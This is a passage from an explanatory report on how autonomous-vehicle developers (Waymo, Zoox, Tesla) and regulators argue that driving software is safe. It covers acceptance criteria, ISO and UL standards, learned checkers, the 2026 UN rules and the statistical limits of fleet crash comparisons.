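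| Cybersecurity | Design | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Design, with tests | Whether each written requirement has passed its tests |
| Risk management | Design process | Remaining risks that Waymo rates above "Very Low" |
| Collision avoidance | Behaviour | How the car does, compared with a model of an attentive driver, when someone else creates the danger |
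| Impeded progress | Behaviour | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Behaviour | Test scores and the rate of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour, some outcomes | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Behaviour | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
| Predicted collision risk | Behaviour and outcomes | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |

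Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the twelve together also cover monitoring for new risks after release.

Only the last criterion in the table relies heavily on observed crashes. Those crashes happened in testing or under earlier releases, because the review takes place before the new release carries passengers. Waymo adds simulated collisions, including simulations of how real near misses could have ended.

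Waymo wrote its criteria to fit any architecture, so none of them requires a checker. A monolithic planner with no onboard check could pass if its predicted risk were low enough. The fallback argument would be part of system safety, where engineers list causes of harm, such as a planner that proposes to drive into a child on a scooter, and estimate the risk before any safeguard acts. If the risk is above the target, they add a safeguard, which could be a checker. To estimate how much the checker lowers the risk, they would need to know how often it misses what the planner misses.

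Under the collision criterion, Waymo also compares each release's predicted collision performance with that of earlier releases and traces changes in performance to specific engineering work. This should catch a release that retraining has made worse at something the simulation represents well.

Including a criterion does not always prevent the failure it describes. The paper covers stranded cars and delays to other vehicles, and notes that the acceptable rate depends on deployment size. Seven months after it was published, the San Francisco power cut left Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo was apparently measuring the right thing, but its targets or its predictions did not allow for so many cars needing help at once.

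Outsiders can't check Waymo's targets because the paper leaves them out. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is reasonable for a common standard, but it means the public knows what Waymo tests its software on but not what results it requires.

### Zoox's combined estimate

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published its framework in September 2026, and CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* reproduces the company's account. Zoox puts more weight on statistics than Waymo does. It estimates how many miles its cars will drive per collision, per injury and per death, combining the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the remote staff. Before any software release that affects safety, these estimates must meet targets that Zoox sets at a level "significantly safer" than human drivers on roads with similar speed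 limits. Zoox doesn't publish the targets either.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo write that a fully quantitative total of risks from such different sources "is not currently achievable". Suppose a company expects driving errors to cause 2.5 deaths per billion miles, vehicle faults 0.5 and mistakes by remote staff 0.5. The total is 3.5, or one death per 286 million miles, and it looks equally precise even if one of the three figures is a guess. If the figure for remote staff was a guess and is ten times too low, the true total is 8, or one death per 125 million miles.

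One advantage of a combined estimate is that a release clearly fails if it misses a threshold set beforehand. A company that weighs a dozen criteria by judgement can always decide that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Besides using the combined estimate, Zoox tests rare emergencies separately, because they hardly affect the average, and requires its car to do at least as well in them as ordinary human drivers would.

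Zoox also describes an extra collision-checking layer that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the planned trajectory is safe, and can intervene. Zoox claims separate perception more clearly than Waymo does for its validation layer. But it doesn't say whether the checker is learned, whether it shares sensors with the planner, or how often both miss the same hazard.

Most of the simulated evidence would not depend on assuming that the planner and checker fail independently, since the simulation can run them together and count the remaining collisions. But Zoox also replays recordings of real driving through new software. If both perception systems miss a child in a recording, the replay will show a collision only if something else has established that the child was there.

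### What the engineering standards cover

Zoox follows ISO 26262 for its sensors, computers, actuator controllers and firmware. Engineers first list what could go wrong and how serious it would be. For each hazard, they set a safety goal and give it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. They then turn the goals into requirements for each component and test whether it meets them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a traceable map from requirements to tests.

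This works well for faults. If the computer that runs the planner crashes, engineers can specify what should happen next and test it. But in the fallback argument's central case, the planner detects the child, predicts that she will stop, and drives on, all without a malfunction. ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger, which comes from the limits of a system working as built, and also covers foreseeable misuse.

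ISO 21448 is also the source of Waymo's terms "acceptance criterion" and "validation target", so it allows for statistical measures. For example, a developer could choose a maximum crash rate as its criterion and a number of test miles as its target. ISO/TS 5083, a specification for designing and testing automated driving systems, uses the same structure. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) dates the specification to 2025.

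ISO/PAS 8800 deals with machine learning directly. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification sets out a life cycle for training data, from deciding what the data must contain to maintaining it after release. Engineers look for gaps in the data that could affect safety and plan countermeasures. They also have to check that the learned component works inside the larger system, monitor it on the road and manage changes to it.

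UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case and requires its argument to be compelling and comprehensible. The table shows how the five documents would apply to a learned planner and to a checker behind it.

| Document | Learned planner | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What happens if its computer or software fails | The same, plus an integrity level if a safety goal depends on the checker |
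| ISO 21448 | Dangerous proposals made with nothing broken | Hazards it misses, and needless braking, with nothing broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Gaps in training data, such as too few children on scooters | The same, if the checker is learned |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Criteria and targets for the driving system as a whole | Its contribution to meeting them |
| UL 4600 | An argument that covers the planner's known weaknesses | Evidence for whatever the argument claims the checker does |

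Together, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 call for a design argument and for measurements. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed computer, and a crash rate would not show how the design handles one. Measurements are needed because ISO 21448 covers errors that occur without a fault, such as misjudging a child, and a diagram of redundant parts would not show whether the system avoids them.

### Can a learned checker earn the same integrity level?

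An integrity level is based on the danger, so replacing a hand-written checker with a learned one doesn't lower it. If the developer relies on the checker to achieve the safety goal of not driving into a person in the car's path, the learned checker has to meet the same level as the hand-written one.

It is much harder to show that a learned checker meets its safety requirements than to show that a hand-written one does. Suppose the checker must reject any trajectory that passes within a metre of a pedestrian. In a hand-written checker, engineers can point to the lines that compare the distance with one metre. In a learned checker, no single part corresponds to that limit, so they can only measure how often the checker is right. Following ISO/PAS 8800's guidance on training data gives further grounds for confidence, but engineers still can't trace the requirement to a specific piece of software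 that implements it.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by letting the learned checker reject trajectories that hand-written rules allow, but never approve ones they forbid. The rules would then have the final veto and carry the high integrity level. If the learned checker missed a danger, the car would be no less safe than with the rules alone. The checker could still cause harm by stopping the car needlessly. Waymo's "hard backstop" might work this way, but its description is too brief to tell.

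The rules would still need to know where the pedestrian is. If a neural network supplies her position, a high integrity level for the check that compares her distance with one metre is little evidence that the car will stop for her. Many hand-written checkers already had this problem, though Chow and colleagues' lidar monitor, which makes only a narrow check of free space, did not.

Splitting the job between two redundant channels doesn't remove the difficulty either, because each channel must meet the original safety requirement on its own. None of the developers discussed here has published an integrity level for a learned checker.

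### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two near-identical texts because the countries involved belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and has no such mutual recognition.

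In the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, says he expects them to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a much earlier date, about a month after the vote.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft that went to the vote. The draft requires a manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk in its intended conditions. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must record data in each car and report safety problems to the authorities after release.

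The draft sets broad requirements for driving, such as that the system's behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that it sets no numerical performance thresholds and mandates no particular technology. Warwick professor Siddartha Khastgir calls the adopted rules technology neutral in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A manufacturer with a monolithic planner can therefore apply on the same terms as one with a modular stack.

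The rules come closest to the fallback argument in their provisions on failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, under which manufacturers would describe how the car responds to failure, including through fallback operation, redundancy or "diversity of systems". A developer could satisfy such a provision with a good account of what happens when a sensor fails. Depending on how an authority interprets "failure", the developer might also have to explain what happens when a planner that is working normally proposes something dangerous.

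The same proposal would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. That documentation would be a natural place for a company like Waymo to explain which mistakes its simulator and planner might share.

The rules require automated driving systems to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver. Police records don't give a crash rate for competent and careful drivers, so a manufacturer can't show that it meets the standard by comparing its fleet with ordinary traffic. It has to argue that its car handles particular situations as such a driver would, which usually means testing the car against a model of that driver.

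So the rules require a design argument and behavioural tests before approval, and observed outcomes afterwards. How strict this is will depend on the authorities. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working party planned a September 2026 review of guidance on what evidence manufacturers should supply, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

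### National and regional rules

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. The vote in Geneva did not change that by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt some or all of the text, or gives notice that it can't. Sidley thought the United States would "almost certainly" not adopt it. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

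Waymo suggested in 2021 that regulators begin by having manufacturers certify their own detailed safety cases. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also asked NHTSA to collect driverless mileage and require reports of whether the car had attempted a minimal risk condition. Such reports would show how often fallbacks are used.

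States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. California's freeway ban on Waymo shows that a regulator can object to one kind of behaviour even when a company has a good injury record.

The European Union requires approval before sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedures and technical specifications for approving fully automated vehicles. Its current version dates from 24 March 2026. The EU's AI Act also classes many driving components as high-risk, but for cars its requirements take effect mainly through vehicle law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard very similar to the UN's, requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. London's supervised robotaxis don't yet test this standard because a person is still responsible for the driving.

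### Tesla's European filing

Tesla has made the clearest attempt to persuade regulators with statistics. It wants to offer Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Europe, where UN Regulation No. 171 limits what driver assistance may do. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows it is at least as safe as the rules require. In its *Article 39* filing, Tesla describes the system's learned trajectory as "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and offers fleet data in place of compliance.

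The main comparison is between Teslas driven by the software and Teslas driven by people, in North America in 2025. Tesla reports each result as a ratio of collision rates, so 0.31 means 69 percent fewer collisions per mile.

| Type of road | Major collisions, compared with manual driving in Teslas with active safety features | Compared with manual driving in Teslas without them |
|---|---|---|
| Main through roads | 0.31 | 0.10 |
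| Busier urban streets | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Local streets | 0.60 | 0.29 |

For minor collisions, the ratios against cars with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. This baseline is fairer because the cars without such features are mostly early models, whose age and equipment could explain much of the gap. On either baseline, the advantage is smallest on local streets, where a robotaxi would meet the child on the scooter.

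The dataset is large, with nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, but Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, all of which may affect when owners choose to use the software. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the software and human drivers are equally safe, with one collision per million miles in easy conditions and four in difficult ones. If 10 percent of the software's miles are difficult, it has 1.3 collisions per million miles. If 40 percent of the manual miles are difficult, human drivers have 2.2. The ratio is 0.59, about the same as Tesla's result for local streets, even though the two are equally safe.

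The same explanation is less plausible for main roads. With those crash rates, it would produce a ratio of 0.31 only if owners never used the software in difficult conditions and about three quarters of manual miles were difficult. Some of the benefit there is probably real. The missing controls could also make Tesla's software look less safe than it is, if owners tend to turn it on in heavy traffic.

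There is less evidence from Europe. Tesla's engineers drove about 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the software. By the $3/n$ rule, this excludes only rates of such collisions above about 3.8 per million miles, roughly the rate of injury crashes among human drivers in Waymo's cities. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events and pass rates of 99.7 percent at pedestrian crossings and 98.9 percent at roundabouts.

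All of these results are for a car with a person watching the road. Tesla classes the system as driver assistance, and the driver must supervise it and intervene when necessary. The filing attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and the system that monitors the driver's attention. It says judging the product only on how well the software carries out manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization".

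In a supervised system, the driver is the fallback, so the collision rate measures the software and the driver together. If the software would cause a major collision every 100,000 miles and drivers prevent 98 percent of them, the fleet has one every 5 million miles. Software that is forty times better has the same rate if less attentive drivers prevent only 20 percent. Without drivers, the first fleet's collision rate would rise fiftyfold, and the second's by only 25 percent. Approval of the supervised system based on this rate would therefore not show that the car is ready to drive without supervision.

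Supervised miles could contribute to a driverless safety case if Tesla simulated what the car would have done without each driver intervention and counted the resulting collisions. Waymo similarly includes simulated outcomes of near misses in its predicted collision rate. The result would depend on the quality of the simulation, but it would at least measure the software's own performance.

Part of Tesla's claim of incompatibility is a real disagreement about whether the rules are good ones. A learned planner may well choose trajectories that a fixed rule forbids. For example, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the speed limit when surrounding traffic does, and to corner harder than the regulation allows. It reports that in 708 samples of driving above the limit, the car stayed at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98 percent of the high-speed cases. Regulators may or may not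 find that persuasive.

Rules can still be applied to a learned planner, since a few lines of software can compare a trajectory's cornering force with a limit. Tesla's filing reports how often automatic emergency braking activates while its software is driving, so at least one safeguard can still intervene. A regulator could accept Tesla's case for looser limits and still require a checker to enforce those limits.

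### Proposals for combining the evidence

Favarò and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between assessing crash rates and assessing behaviour in individual situations. They want a developer to predict a release's crash rate before deployment, show that it behaves acceptably in particular scenarios, and then compare the prediction with actual crashes on the road.

In their 2023 framework, Favarò and colleagues also examine the safety argument itself. They assess from the top down whether the claims support the conclusion, and from the bottom up whether each piece of evidence is credible. Separately, they assess whether the company does what the documents describe. They are responding to Nancy Leveson's criticism that people who write safety cases tend to collect favourable evidence.

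The conservative Bayesian method combines the two kinds of evidence by using design evidence to set the assessor's initial confidence in a release. That evidence counts only as far as the assessor can justify it, and a checker justifies little confidence if nobody has measured its independence.

For the child on the scooter, a combined case might begin with the claim that the checker would reject a trajectory towards her even if the planner had missed her. Engineers could test this by deleting her from the planner's object list. They would then run the scene many times with different speeds, vans and weather, and compare the car with an attentive human driver. They would use the results to predict how often the fleet will injure pedestrians, and publish the prediction before the release. If injuries then happened at twice the predicted rate, the developer would know that one of the earlier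 claims was probably wrong, and would have a short list of claims to check.

Someone other than the developer would have to be able to check each step. Waymo's own steering committee and safety board review its releases, while the UN rules provide for outside audits. Consumer Reports would accept assessment by a government agency or independent experts. An assessor with access to Waymo's records could ask how many of the planner's dangerous trajectories the validation layer had let through, and ask again after each retraining.
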